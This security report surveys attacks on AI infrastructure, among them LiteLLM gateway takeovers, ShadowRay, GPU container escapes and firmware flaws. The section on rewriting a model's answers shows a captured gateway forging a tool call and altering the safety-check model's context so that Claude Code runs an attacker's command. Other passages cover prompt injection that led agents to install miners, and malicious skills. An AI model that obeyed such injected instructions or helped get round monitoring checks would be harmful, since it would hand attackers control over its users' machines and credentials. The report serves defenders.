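Triton can run models through a separate Python process. Triton and this process exchange data through shared memory, which both can read and write, because this is faster than sending messages. Triton also lets clients on the same machine set up their own shared memory so they don't have to send large inputs over the network.

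Wiz's researchers combined three flaws in Triton. An unusually large request triggered an error message that disclosed the name of the private memory area (CVE-2025-23320). A client could then register that name as if the area were its own, because Triton didn't check who owned the area. This let the client read and write the private area through Triton's ordinary functions, and it could take over the server by corrupting the data there (CVE-2025-23319 and CVE-2025-23334). NVIDIA fixed all three flaws in version 25.07.

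Each program had accepted a hard-to-guess name as proof that a message came from the other. Isolating the cluster would not have removed this weakness, because a server has to accept requests from at least one client. In the shop, the gateway would be the only client, and an intruder there could have used the flaws to move on to the engine. A model's output is also untrusted input to its engine, even when no client is malicious.

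### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray is an open-source framework for spreading Python work across a cluster. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created it, and the company Anyscale maintains it. AI developers use it to prepare data, train models and coordinate inference engines, including vLLM. Users submit programs, called jobs, and Ray runs them on the cluster's machines.

By default, Ray accepted jobs without a login from anyone who could reach its control interface. In 2023, security researchers reported this as a vulnerability, and it became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale disputed the report, as the CVE entry notes. The company argued that Ray is meant to run its users' code, and that it had already told operators in the documentation to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network.

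Both sides had a point. Pickle in a control channel is an accident that developers can remove, but Ray has to run programs to be useful. The dispute still left operators worse informed. Anyscale did not issue a patch, and some security scanners don't report disputed entries, so a scan could find no problem even when a cluster was open.

In March 2024, Oligo's researchers reported that attackers had been using the open clusters since at least September 2023. The campaign, which Oligo named ShadowRay, had reached hundreds of clusters. The attackers submitted jobs in the ordinary way and didn't need an exploit in the usual sense. They used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, and they collected database passwords, cloud credentials and keys to model providers.

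In November 2025, two years after the flaw became public, the company described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used captured clusters to find and infect others. They used Ray's scheduling features to help spread the malware to every machine in a cluster.

CVE-2025-62593, also published in November 2025, affected people who had followed Anyscale's advice. A developer running Ray on a laptop, where it listens only on localhost, could be attacked by visiting a malicious web page on the same machine. Browsers normally stop a page from communicating freely with other sites. In DNS rebinding, the attacker changes the network address behind the page's domain name to that of the visitor's own machine, so the browser treats the local service as part of the malicious site.

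Ray tried to reject requests from browsers by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser. Firefox and Safari let a web page change that header, so the page could submit a job to Ray and run code on the laptop running it. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw and introduced login tokens for Ray clusters, but operators have to turn them on.

### How well the private-network argument holds

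Maintainers of several of these projects argue that their internal services belong only on private networks. vLLM's maintainers advise operators to put the machines on an isolated network and block incoming connections to every port except the one for ordinary requests. One correctly configured firewall protects every internal port, including those with undiscovered flaws. It would have kept outsiders away from the open sockets in SGLang, LMCache and llama.cpp, and from the clusters that the ShadowRay attackers used.

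But it requires operators to know which ports are open, and the software has often made that hard, so exposure is not entirely their fault. SGLang's scheduler listened on every interface by default, as PyTorch did in the vLLM flaw described earlier, and so did deployments copied from LMCache's Kubernetes example. OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* describes a vLLM socket that opened on all interfaces in every multi-machine cluster, whether or not the cluster used it. The socket sent out only internal data of no use to an attacker, but an operator would have had no reason to expect it to be open.

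A private network also doesn't help when an attacker can make a program inside it send the request. The browser on the developer's laptop was one such program, and MLflow, widely used software for recording experiments and storing models, was another. Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* on August 20 that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-64849 to steal credentials.

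That flaw allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send a request to an address the outsider chooses. The firewall lets the request through because it comes from a trusted machine. This is especially useful to attackers when the target is a cloud server, because many cloud servers can obtain temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders can't contact directly.

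Inference engines can have the same weakness. If a customer sends the shop a link to a photo instead of the photo itself, the engine may follow the link, which could point to an internal service. vLLM lets operators list the sites from which it may fetch media. Its documentation also recommends considering a setting that stops the engine from following redirects, because a permitted site could otherwise redirect the request to a forbidden address.

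The argument is weakest once an intruder controls any machine on the network. The vLLM flaw in the ShadowMQ group was useful mainly to such an intruder, and the malicious packages described earlier could have given an attacker that control. Company networks also contain many machines that don't need to reach the GPUs. Faisal notes that operators often run llama.cpp's RPC server on internal networks that are broader than they realize.

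These services therefore need network isolation, but isolation alone is not enough. Maintainers can reasonably leave encryption of bulk data to the network, since encrypting that data would slow the services most. That doesn't justify accepting pickle in control messages or listening on all network interfaces by default, because the fixes in LMCache, TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max show that developers can change both.

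### How many servers strangers can reach

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou and colleagues (2025) made the largest academic count, using internet-wide measurements to identify 320,102 public language-model services built with 15 frameworks. More than 40% of the endpoints used unencrypted connections. Servers running Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own machine, answered over 35% of the researchers' requests without a login.

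Some operators intentionally offer their models to anyone, so the share of requests that succeeded without a login is more informative than the total. The study dates from the first half of 2025, and both the software and the number of operators have changed a great deal since.

Oligo Security searched for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of sockets open to the internet. It gives no exact count or date for the search. The search doesn't show how many inference engines were vulnerable, because many programs unrelated to AI use ZeroMQ and the company says only that some of the sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers.

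In its report on ShadowRay 2.0, the company counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign less than two years earlier. Part of the increase may come from a different way of counting, or from decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. The count is far larger than the number of clusters shown to be compromised.

In September 2026, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet. About 290 of them (9.6%) accepted a default master key or required no login. This is the best-defined vendor figure because the scan tested whether a stranger could get in, whereas the Ray and ZeroMQ counts only showed that a service was there.

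These counts leave out servers reachable only from inside a company's network. Nobody can count those from the internet, but an intruder with one employee's stolen login may be able to connect to them.

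## AI gateways, agent frameworks and tool connectors

An intruder can gain more from an AI gateway than from the inference engine behind it. The engine usually holds one model, while the gateway can hold credentials for every model, provider and tool that a company's AI applications use.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an attacker can reach by running code on a LiteLLM gateway. Keys to outside model providers are in plain text if the operator put them in a configuration file or environment settings. The salt key that decrypts the keys in LiteLLM's database is on the same machine. A gateway that also manages MCP connections holds the login tokens for those tools. The gateway may also log prompts and answers, and the logs can contain credentials. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some custom checks had caused the gateway to copy users' API keys into its spending logs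 and monitoring records.

An intruder in the shop's gateway could read customers' complaints, the order details the agent looks up, and anything the shop's programmers paste into a coding assistant that uses the same gateway. The intruder could copy the keys and run up the shop's bills from elsewhere. By default, LiteLLM doesn't tie the keys it issues to a network address (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-42208*). The intruder could also raise spending limits, redirect difficult questions to another model or alter the answers. If the refund tool is connected through the gateway, the intruder could call it with the shop's own credentials, without involving a model.

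None of this requires a flaw in the shop's own applications. They treat whatever the gateway returns as the model's answer, and the providers receive a valid key, so neither can easily detect the intruder.

### A connection test that started programs

LiteLLM lets users test an MCP connector before saving its settings. Many connectors are local programs that the client starts with a command from the connector's settings and then exchanges messages with through standard input and output (stdio). To test one of these connectors, LiteLLM has to run the command.

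According to the CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026), the test feature accepted these settings from anyone with a valid key, without checking their role. An employee whose key was meant only for asking models questions could therefore run any command on the gateway's machine with the gateway's privileges. This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affected LiteLLM from version 1.74.2 until version 1.83.7, which restricted the test to administrators.

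In April, LiteLLM told its users that attackers needed a valid key to reach this feature. That stopped being true in late May, when researchers disclosed CVE-2026-48710 (BadHost) in Starlette, the web library also involved in the vLLM login bypass described earlier.

A web request contains the path of the function the sender wants and a Host header that names the site. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-161* (2026) explains that Starlette combined the two to reconstruct the full address but didn't validate the header, so a sender could put part of a path in it. Starlette still used the real path to choose which function to run, so a login check that relied on the reconstructed address could approve a harmless-looking request while Starlette ran a protected function. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai reported in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* that this let attackers exploit vulnerable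 LiteLLM gateways without a key if they used Starlette 1.0.0 or earlier. Starlette 1.0.1 fixed the flaw.

The Starlette flaw scored only 6.5 for severity. SecWest's *BadHost* argues that this understates the danger, because the score describes a mismatch inside the library, while the harm depends on what other programs do with the address. The LiteLLM flaw scored 8.7 on the assumption that the attacker had a key. Horizon3.ai rated the combination 10.0. Neither individual score showed that an attacker without a key could take over the gateway.

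CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on June 8, 2026, and gave US federal agencies two weeks to address it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reported that no details of the attacks were public and that nobody had confirmed that the attackers used BadHost. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, the Shadowserver Foundation's decoy servers were still recording exploitation attempts in early November, although the 30-day average was less than half the 90-day average.

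### What attackers did after getting in

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), published in August, describes a LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated. Gund and Maniath judged with high confidence that the attackers entered through the exposed gateway, and found the evidence consistent with the two flaws above.

The attackers first read the gateway's environment settings and picked out provider keys, LiteLLM's master key and the database login. Their program had three ways to send this data out, in case one failed. They later used the database login to copy LiteLLM's records of models and issued keys. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency, removed other criminals' miners, and added a login key so they could return. Installing the fixed version of LiteLLM would not have removed that login key or revoked the stolen credentials.

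Microsoft found an attack on RAGFlow, a program that lets models answer questions from a company's documents. The attackers modified the part that handles new provider keys so that it sent them a copy of each key an administrator entered. If an operator had discovered the theft and entered replacement keys in the same installation, the attackers would have received those too.

The third target was Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The attackers probably bypassed its login and then used its normal task feature to run their own tasks. They collected secrets from other containers on the machine and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

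Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports similar behaviour on decoy servers. Attackers used LiteLLM's connection test to start a miner. Their command then sent the reply a real connector would send, so the test appeared to succeed. The command also deleted the miner's files while the miner kept running. Other attackers extracted the master key from the running gateway's memory. On gateways with the default master key, they asked the model to name itself, which would help them decide whether to steal the provider's key or use the model at the owner's expense.

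Attackers also exploited CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in LiteLLM's MCP gateway that Wiz researchers had found. When the gateway could not validate a login token, it treated the sender as an unrestricted user instead of rejecting the request.

Decoy servers can't show how many real gateways attackers have entered, but these attackers clearly had tools written specifically for LiteLLM. Their motives are harder to judge. Most of these cases involve mining, including a June case reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), in which the security company Darktrace detected it on a LiteLLM server with access to Amazon's hosted models. But mining is easy to notice because it uses a lot of processing power, so published cases probably underrepresent attackers who only copy keys. Wiz mentions that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to the LiteLLM attacks. CISA's June entry, reproduced in CIRCL's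 *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)*, listed ransomware use as unknown.

### Stealing keys through the login check

LiteLLM checks a user's key by looking it up in its database. From version 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, it inserted the supplied key directly into the text of an SQL database command. An attacker could send database instructions instead of a key, and the database would run them, a long-known type of attack called SQL injection.

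The flaw, CVE-2026-42208, was especially dangerous because LiteLLM does the lookup before it authenticates the user, so an attacker needed no account. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw by passing the key separately from the command, so the database treats the key only as text to look up.

LiteLLM published an advisory about the flaw on its GitHub page on April 20, 2026. GitHub's main advisory database, which supplies many automatic alerts, listed it on April 24. Clark's team at the security company Sysdig recorded the first attack 36 hours after that listing and more than five days after LiteLLM's advisory. The attacker requested only the three tables that hold issued keys, provider credentials and environment settings. The requests eventually used LiteLLM's unusual capitalization of a table name, which suggests that the attacker, or an AI model helping them, had studied the source code. CISA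 had added the flaw to its catalog by May 11, according to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*.

Sysdig saw no sign that this attacker obtained or used a key. A description of the flaw by the security company Miggo suggests that the recorded requests could not have reached the vulnerable command. If so, the incident is good evidence that attackers wanted the gateway's database, but not that they could read it. Miggo built a working attack in its laboratory that recovered a key, then used it to exploit a second flaw and run commands inside the gateway's container.

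### Employees who could make themselves administrators

Obsidian Security found another flaw in LiteLLM (CVE-2026-47101), which let anyone with an ordinary account create a key that worked for administrators' functions. When users create a key, they can list the functions it may use. This list was supposed to restrict the key's permissions, but LiteLLM also let it grant permissions the user didn't have.

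With that key, the employee could change their own role to administrator, because LiteLLM checked whose record a user was editing but not which fields (CVE-2026-47102). Administrators could also upload custom checks written in Python, and the sandbox for that code was easy to escape (CVE-2026-40217). Obsidian Security rates the severity of the whole chain at 9.9. It reported the flaws in February 2026, and version 1.83.14, released on April 25, was the first with all the fixes.

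The functions that changed roles and installed checks relied on an earlier step to keep ordinary users out. Once that step failed, no later step verified that the user was an administrator. The same weakness made BadHost so harmful. An operator can reduce the damage by giving administrator rights to very few people and treating each of them as someone who can run programs on the server.

### Rewriting a model's answers

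Obsidian Security then demonstrated that an attacker can do more with a captured gateway than steal from it. The victim was a developer using Claude Code through a LiteLLM gateway. Claude Code runs on the developer's computer and carries out any tool calls in the model's replies. These are structured requests to read a file or run a command. The developer had chosen a mode in which a second model approves each call instead of the developer.

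The researchers used their access to the gateway to register a callback, a piece of code that LiteLLM runs on every request and response. Callbacks are a normal feature, and those loaded from the configuration file don't appear in LiteLLM's administration pages. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway passed the message to the provider and received an ordinary answer, but the callback replaced it with a tool call that ran the researchers' command.

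Claude Code sent the call to the second model for a safety check. That request also went through the gateway, and the callback changed its context so that the command appeared to be allowed. Claude Code ran the command, which gave the researchers a remote shell on the developer's computer. The callback then removed traces of the forged call from the next message to the provider.

This is the clearest demonstration so far of a compromise spreading from one AI system to another. The attack didn't need to fool the main model, so training it to resist malicious instructions would not have helped. Encryption wouldn't have helped either, because the gateway has to decrypt traffic to route it. The safety check failed because it used the same path as the answers it was meant to check.

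A developer's computer often holds passwords for source code, cloud services and package indexes. An attacker who reached such a computer in this way could use its passwords to publish malicious packages like those described earlier, and use those packages to attack other companies' gateways. The attacker would still have to direct each step, because nothing in the demonstration copied itself.

Obsidian Security staged this attack under favourable conditions, and neither Microsoft nor Wiz describes real attackers rewriting answers. But once someone controls the gateway, the final steps need no unusual skill. A company that resells cheap access to models has the same control without breaking in, because its customers send everything through its servers.

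The most dependable protection is to limit what the agent can do on the receiving computer, for example by running Claude Code in a container without the developer's passwords. Sending the safety check directly to the provider would have stopped the callback from altering it, though the check might still have approved a harmful command. In the shop, a forged answer could contain an instruction to pay a refund, and the limit in the refund tool's code would restrict the loss.

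### When text given to a model triggers a code flaw

Prompt injection and code flaws can both let an attacker run commands on a server, but in prompt injection the software works as intended. The model follows instructions in the attacker's text and uses a tool it has permission to use.

Wiz recorded attacks of this kind on decoy servers running LangChain, a popular agent framework, and several similar products. The attackers sent prompts meant to make an agent contact a server they controlled. If the agent did so, they knew that it had a command-line tool and would run commands for strangers. Some then had the agent install a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz didn't capture the prompts and inferred their likely wording from the commands that followed. An operator can prevent this by removing the command-line tool or confining it to a sandbox.

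A code flaw causes a program to mishandle data, regardless of who wrote the data. In December 2025, Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported a code flaw in LangChain, CVE-2025-68664, that an attacker could trigger through prompt injection.

LangChain can save its objects as structured text and rebuild them later. It marks each saved object with a special label, but it didn't distinguish these labels from identical ones in ordinary data. If an attacker's data contained the label, LangChain could rebuild that data as one of its own objects, which could expose secrets from environment variables or create objects with harmful side effects.

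The attacker didn't need direct access to the saved data, because a model's reply can carry extra fields that LangChain saves and reloads during normal work. A customer of the shop could have written a complaint that led the model to put labelled data in those fields, and LangChain would then have saved and reloaded it. The flaw has a severity of 9.3. Versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of the `langchain-core` package mark such data as ordinary text, limit which objects LangChain can rebuild, and no longer read secrets from the environment by default.

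A customer may still be able to make the model write the same reply, but the repaired LangChain reloads it as plain data. Developers can look for similar flaws by assuming that an attacker writes the model's output. If a program exposes secrets or runs code because it misreads that output, they can fix the program. If the harm comes from a tool call the model was allowed to make, they have to change the model's permissions.

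Some agent software has code flaws that don't involve a model. Langflow is a visual tool for building agents from parts that can contain Python code. Its function for checking this code for errors ran some of the code and required no login (CVE-2025-3248). CISA added this flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. In March 2026, it added CVE-2026-33017, which let visitors to a publicly shared Langflow agent substitute their own version, including its Python code.

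LiteLLM's connection test and Langflow's code check had the same weakness. Developers seem to have treated both as previews and protected them less carefully than features that save or publish something, even though a preview that runs code is just as dangerous.

### Who is responsible for connectors that start programs

Later versions of LiteLLM still start stdio connectors as local programs, but only administrators can register them, and LiteLLM allows only certain commands. Obsidian Security, acting as an administrator, could still run arbitrary commands on version 1.88.0 because a permitted program could start others. The company calls this a trade-off rather than a bug, since a gateway that starts local connectors has to run programs.

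In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that the problem was in the protocol's official software library, which Anthropic created. The library's stdio function runs whatever command it receives. OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the library, which would have protected many products at once. According to OX Security, Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was expected and that developers are responsible for checking the commands they pass to the library. LiteLLM treated the issue as a flaw in its own product (CVE-2026-30623) and restricted the affected features.

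Anthropic's answer is reasonable for a program on someone's own computer. The user chooses a connector and runs it with their own privileges, as with any other software, and the library can't know whether the user or a stranger supplied the command. It is less convincing for a shared server, where one person's settings can start a program on a machine that holds everyone's keys. Wiz warns that any tool that tests a connector by starting it has the same weakness if an attacker can reach the test. A library that refused every command the developer hadn't approved would have made this danger harder to overlook, but LiteLLM's list of permitted commands shows that such a rule can easily be too loose.

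The shop can avoid the problem by running each connector as a separate service, in its own container and with only the credentials it needs. The gateway would then connect to these services over the network and never have to start a program.

Connecting to someone else's remote server carries a different risk. At first, many applications could use only local connectors, so their users installed `mcp-remote`, a small program that passes messages to a remote server. When the server required a login, it sent the address of its login page, which `mcp-remote` passed to the operating system to open. In 2025, JFrog's researchers found that a malicious server could send an address that made the user's computer run a command. The user only had to connect to the server for the attack to work. This flaw, CVE-2025-6514, had a severity score of 9.6 and was fixed in version 0.1.16.

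### Malicious connectors and skills

A connector's author can also cause harm without exploiting any flaw. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on `postmark-mcp`, an unofficial connector that let agents send email through Postmark. It worked normally for fifteen versions, but the next one secretly sent a copy of every email to an address belonging to its author. The agent had permission to send email and the connector still sent each email as intended, so the user saw nothing unusual.

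Agents can also load skills, which are folders of written instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts. In early 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a public collection for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and classified 341 as malicious. Many of these contained instructions for the user to install a supposedly necessary program that stole passwords.

Skills are difficult to scan because the harmful part can be an ordinary sentence. An instruction to upload a log file to a website may be helpful in one skill and theft in another, and a scanner that looks for dangerous code will flag neither. A reviewer has to know what the task requires. The shop should treat a new skill like a new program. Someone should read all of it, keep a copy of the approved version, and first run it with an agent that can't reach customer records or pay refunds.

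## Containers, GPU drivers and server management firmware

Running an untrusted model or tool connector in a container protects an organization only if code inside the container can't escape. Containers that use a GPU offer more ways to escape than ordinary ones, because the software that connects them to the GPU runs outside the container with high privileges.

### How several customers share a GPU server

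GPU servers are expensive, so cloud providers often run several customers' jobs on one machine. They keep the customers apart mainly with virtual machines or containers. A hypervisor divides a computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating-system kernel. The provider can give each virtual machine one or more whole GPUs, or use NVIDIA's vGPU software to split a GPU between several virtual machines. Containers are lighter and start faster because they share the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. Many providers put containers inside virtual machines, but some let different customers' containers share a kernel.

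The kernel hides the host's files and other customers' processes from each container, and limits how much memory and processor time the container can use. To use a GPU, a program in a container needs the GPU's device files, through which it sends requests to the driver. It also needs NVIDIA libraries that work with the host's driver, but whoever builds the container image can't know the driver's version in advance. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit therefore adds the device files and libraries as each container starts, which only a privileged process on the host can do.

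Wiz explains that the Toolkit's helper program does this after the image's files are in place but before the main security restrictions take effect. The helper has full rights over the host while it handles files that a stranger may have arranged.

### The first Container Toolkit escape and its incomplete fix

In 2024, Wiz's researchers found that a malicious image could exploit this moment through CVE-2024-0132, a flaw with a severity score of 9.0. Some images carry their own NVIDIA compatibility libraries, and the helper made these available elsewhere in the container. It first listed the library files and worked out their paths inside the container, then attached them one at a time.

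Attaching one item could change where the next path led. The researchers built an image with a path that was harmless during the first step but pointed outside the container by the second. The helper then attached the host's entire file system to the container. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, the same type as the Diffusers flaw that let a publisher change a repository between two requests.

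The container could read the host's files but not change them. However, it could send commands to Docker, the program that managed the containers. The researchers used this access to start a second container with full privileges, which gave them control of the host.

Wiz found several vulnerable cloud providers. At some, an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's stricter container sandbox, although the last step of the attack needed changes on some Linux systems. Operators who used the Container Device Interface, a newer way of adding devices to containers, avoided the vulnerable code.

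NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, version 1.16.2, which Wiz (2024) advised operators to install, but it didn't fully close the hole. Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team with noticing this, while Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes finding the gap during an analysis of the patch that October. The remaining flaw received its own number on February 12, 2025 (GCVE, *CVE-2025-23359*, 2025). Operators who had updated promptly therefore stayed vulnerable for more than four months, most with no way of knowing.

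Version 1.17.4 fixed both flaws in its default configuration. According to Trend Micro, turning on the option to take compatibility libraries from the container makes the system vulnerable again.

### The second escape

Wiz's researchers reported another escape, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. It also had a severity of 9.0 and involved compatibility libraries, but was much easier to exploit.

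Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a vulnerability in a hook, a small program that runs at a set point while a container starts. Hooks of this type inherit environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) from the container image unless the developer prevents it. One such variable in Linux makes a program load an extra library. An attacker could put a malicious library in the image and set that variable, and the hook would load the library with full rights over the host. On a shared server, the attacker could then read or alter every other customer's data and models.

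The second flaw affected Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Before version 1.17.5, it affected only systems using the Container Device Interface, which had protected them from the first escape. It reached the ordinary mode in 1.17.5, one version after NVIDIA restricted the older way of handling compatibility libraries, so the fix for the first flaw may have helped spread the second.

NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15, 59 days after the report. Administrators could install Toolkit version 1.17.8 or disable the hook. The flaw also affected NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs drivers and the Toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Wiz listed Operator versions up to 25.3.1 as affected, but SC Media reported that NVIDIA's bulletin listed them only up to 25.3.0. Wiz's instructions for adding the repaired Toolkit cover only versions before 25.3.1, so NVIDIA's range is probably right.

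SC Media also reported an estimate by Wiz, based on more than 100,000 public cloud environments, that about 37% could be vulnerable. That figure reflects how widely operators had installed the Toolkit. Far fewer operators would let a stranger choose which image to run, but anyone who downloads a ready-made image from a public site takes a similar risk. A firewall offers little protection because the attack arrives inside the image.

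### Escapes in 2026

A third Toolkit flaw followed in July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another time-of-check to time-of-use error in versions up to 1.19.0 that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no suitable workaround.

NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.5, assuming an attacker who already had an account, such as a customer of a shared GPU service. Amazon scored it 8.3, assuming an outsider who needed a legitimate user to do something first, presumably run a malicious image. Both situations are realistic, and the shop would face the second.

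NVIDIA has also had to fix a sandbox made for AI agents. *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (Security NEXT, 2026) reports 18 flaws that NVIDIA disclosed on August 25 in NemoClaw and OpenShell, two products for running agents. Two flaws in OpenShell had a severity of 9.9. One let code escape from the sandbox, and in the other, OpenShell did not reject forbidden input when someone set up a sandbox. A third, less severe flaw let a malicious gateway run commands.

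Monitoring software adds another privileged component to many GPU servers. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, October 2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes measurements from the GPUs. Hundreds of servers were exposed to the flaw on the internet. Crashing the exporter could hide the sudden rise in GPU use that often reveals a cryptocurrency miner, though it doesn't give access to a model.

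After both of its discoveries, Wiz advised providers to supplement containers with a stronger barrier, such as virtualization. An attacker who escapes from a container inside a virtual machine normally reaches only that machine's kernel. But hypervisors have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a virtual machine could read the host's memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a company that runs customers' code. Researchers achieved full code execution on the host only in a laboratory.

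### Flaws in the GPU driver

Patching the Toolkit doesn't protect the driver, which every container with a GPU can send requests to. Part of the driver runs in the host's kernel, so a mistake in handling a request can give the sender control of the whole machine.

The GPU driver manages memory for many programs at once, supports several generations of GPUs and accepts many different commands, which gives attackers a lot to try. On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver, which AI servers also use. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA rated 63 of them high severity and 35 medium. Most were familiar mistakes, such as reading or writing outside an allotted area of memory or using memory after releasing it. Flaws in the vGPU software, at least one of them critical, brought the total to 114.

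NVIDIA's October 2024 bulletin listed eight flaws in the same two products. The driver is unlikely to have become fourteen times worse in two years. Researchers and AI models now find many more bugs in all kinds of software, and Security NEXT's headlines from the same period include 327 fixes in one release of the Chrome browser. The number of flaws in a bulletin is therefore a better indication of how hard people are looking for them than of how safe the driver is.

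In May 2022, NVIDIA published the source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver, known as the open kernel modules, which let outsiders examine it more closely. In 2025, researchers at the French security company Quarkslab found two flaws in this code that a user without special rights could trigger (CVE-2025-23280 and CVE-2025-23300), and used them to read and write the kernel's memory. NVIDIA fixed both that October. The open kernel modules pass much of the work to firmware on a small processor inside the GPU, and NVIDIA has not published that firmware's source code.

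Fuzzing a GPU driver is difficult because the driver normally needs a real GPU, and many of its functions work only after a long sequence of earlier requests, which random testing from an idle driver has trouble producing. In *Moneta* (2025), Jung, Jang and colleagues recorded the driver's state while ordinary programs were using a GPU, then restored that state on machines without a GPU and fuzzed many copies in parallel. They tested drivers from NVIDIA, AMD and Arm and found previously unknown bugs.

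Faults in a GPU's memory chips can lead to the same result as a driver flaw. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that used such faults to gain full control of a host.

### The NHN Cloud breach, November 2026

Until late 2026, the public evidence about GPU drivers in shared clouds came mostly from researchers. On December 6, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, announced that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into containers in its Gwangju region, where it runs the country's National AI Data Center.

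The company dates the first known intrusion attempt to November 29. It later found malware on some of its hypervisors. Customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the company isolated the affected machines, revoked privileges and disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool.

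It is still unclear how the attackers got from the containers to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* notes that a driver flaw is a plausible route but that NHN Cloud has not described one. NHN Cloud has not named the driver version or any CVE number either. NVIDIA's September fixes had been available for 60 days by November 29, but the attackers may have used other flaws, including ones NVIDIA didn't yet know about. They may instead have used the compromised management tool, since such tools often have rights on many machines.

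The damage spread beyond users of GPU services. On December 8, the digital payment company NHN Payco disclosed a leak of customer data, which Edaily's *NHN페이코, 606만 회원정보 유출…클라우드 사고 여파* (2026) attributes to the NHN Cloud breach. Edaily reports that the leak affected roughly 6.06 million members, which matches the combined total of about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants in The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026). The stolen data included some national identity numbers and photographs of identity documents. Payco said that key information was encrypted and that the attackers had not obtained the decryption keys.

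If the company's account is right, this is the clearest known case of criminals using a GPU driver to break into a cloud. It also shows why a virtual machine gives less protection than it seems to when an intruder can reach the provider's management systems.

### The computer that manages the server

An attacker who controls the host's kernel can often reach the next level down, the baseboard management controller, which has its own processor, memory and network connection. Administrators use it to restart a crashed server, view its screen remotely, install an operating system or update other firmware. A data centre with thousands of servers would be hard to run without it.

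The controller keeps its firmware on a chip on the server board, so reinstalling the operating system, or even replacing every disk, leaves the firmware unchanged. Malicious firmware can then infect the new system through the same functions that administrators use. Updating the firmware may not remove the malicious code, because the infected controller often carries out the update itself. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware in HPE controllers that repeatedly wiped servers' disks. The malware blocked firmware updates but displayed the new version number, so the administrator believed the update had worked.

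This matters especially when a provider rents out whole servers. In research published in 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the controller's firmware, created an extra account and returned the machine. When the researchers rented the same server again, IBM had deleted the account, but the altered firmware remained. IBM responded by rewriting the firmware between customers.

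### MegaRAC and the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog

Many server makers adapt their management firmware from MegaRAC, a product of the American company AMI, so one mistake by AMI can affect several brands. Eclypsium found such a mistake in 2024 while studying AMI's fix for an earlier one.

A MegaRAC controller accepts some requests without a password if they come from the server it is installed in. It recognized these requests partly by a header that an outside sender could forge, so anyone who could reach the controller over the network could create an administrator account. An intruder on the server itself could do the same through the internal connection. With administrator rights, an attacker could install malware, replace firmware or permanently damage the server. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Eclypsium confirmed it in equipment from several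 makers, including HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server built for AI work.

AMI released its patch on March 11, 2025, and Eclypsium published its findings a week later. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on June 25, the first entry for a baseboard management controller, and gave federal agencies until July 16 to act. CISA didn't describe the attacks, so the entry is evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but not that anyone used it against AI servers.

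### Supermicro's firmware check

A controller should install new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. NVIDIA's security researchers found a way around this check on servers from Supermicro, a large maker of AI hardware (CVE-2024-10237). Supermicro released a fix in January 2025.

A firmware file contains a table that lists the parts covered by the signature, and the controller read this table from the same file it was checking. An attacker could move the genuine, signed contents to an unused part of the file and put malicious code where they had been. If the attacker also edited the table to point to the new location, the controller would check the genuine contents there and the signature would still match.

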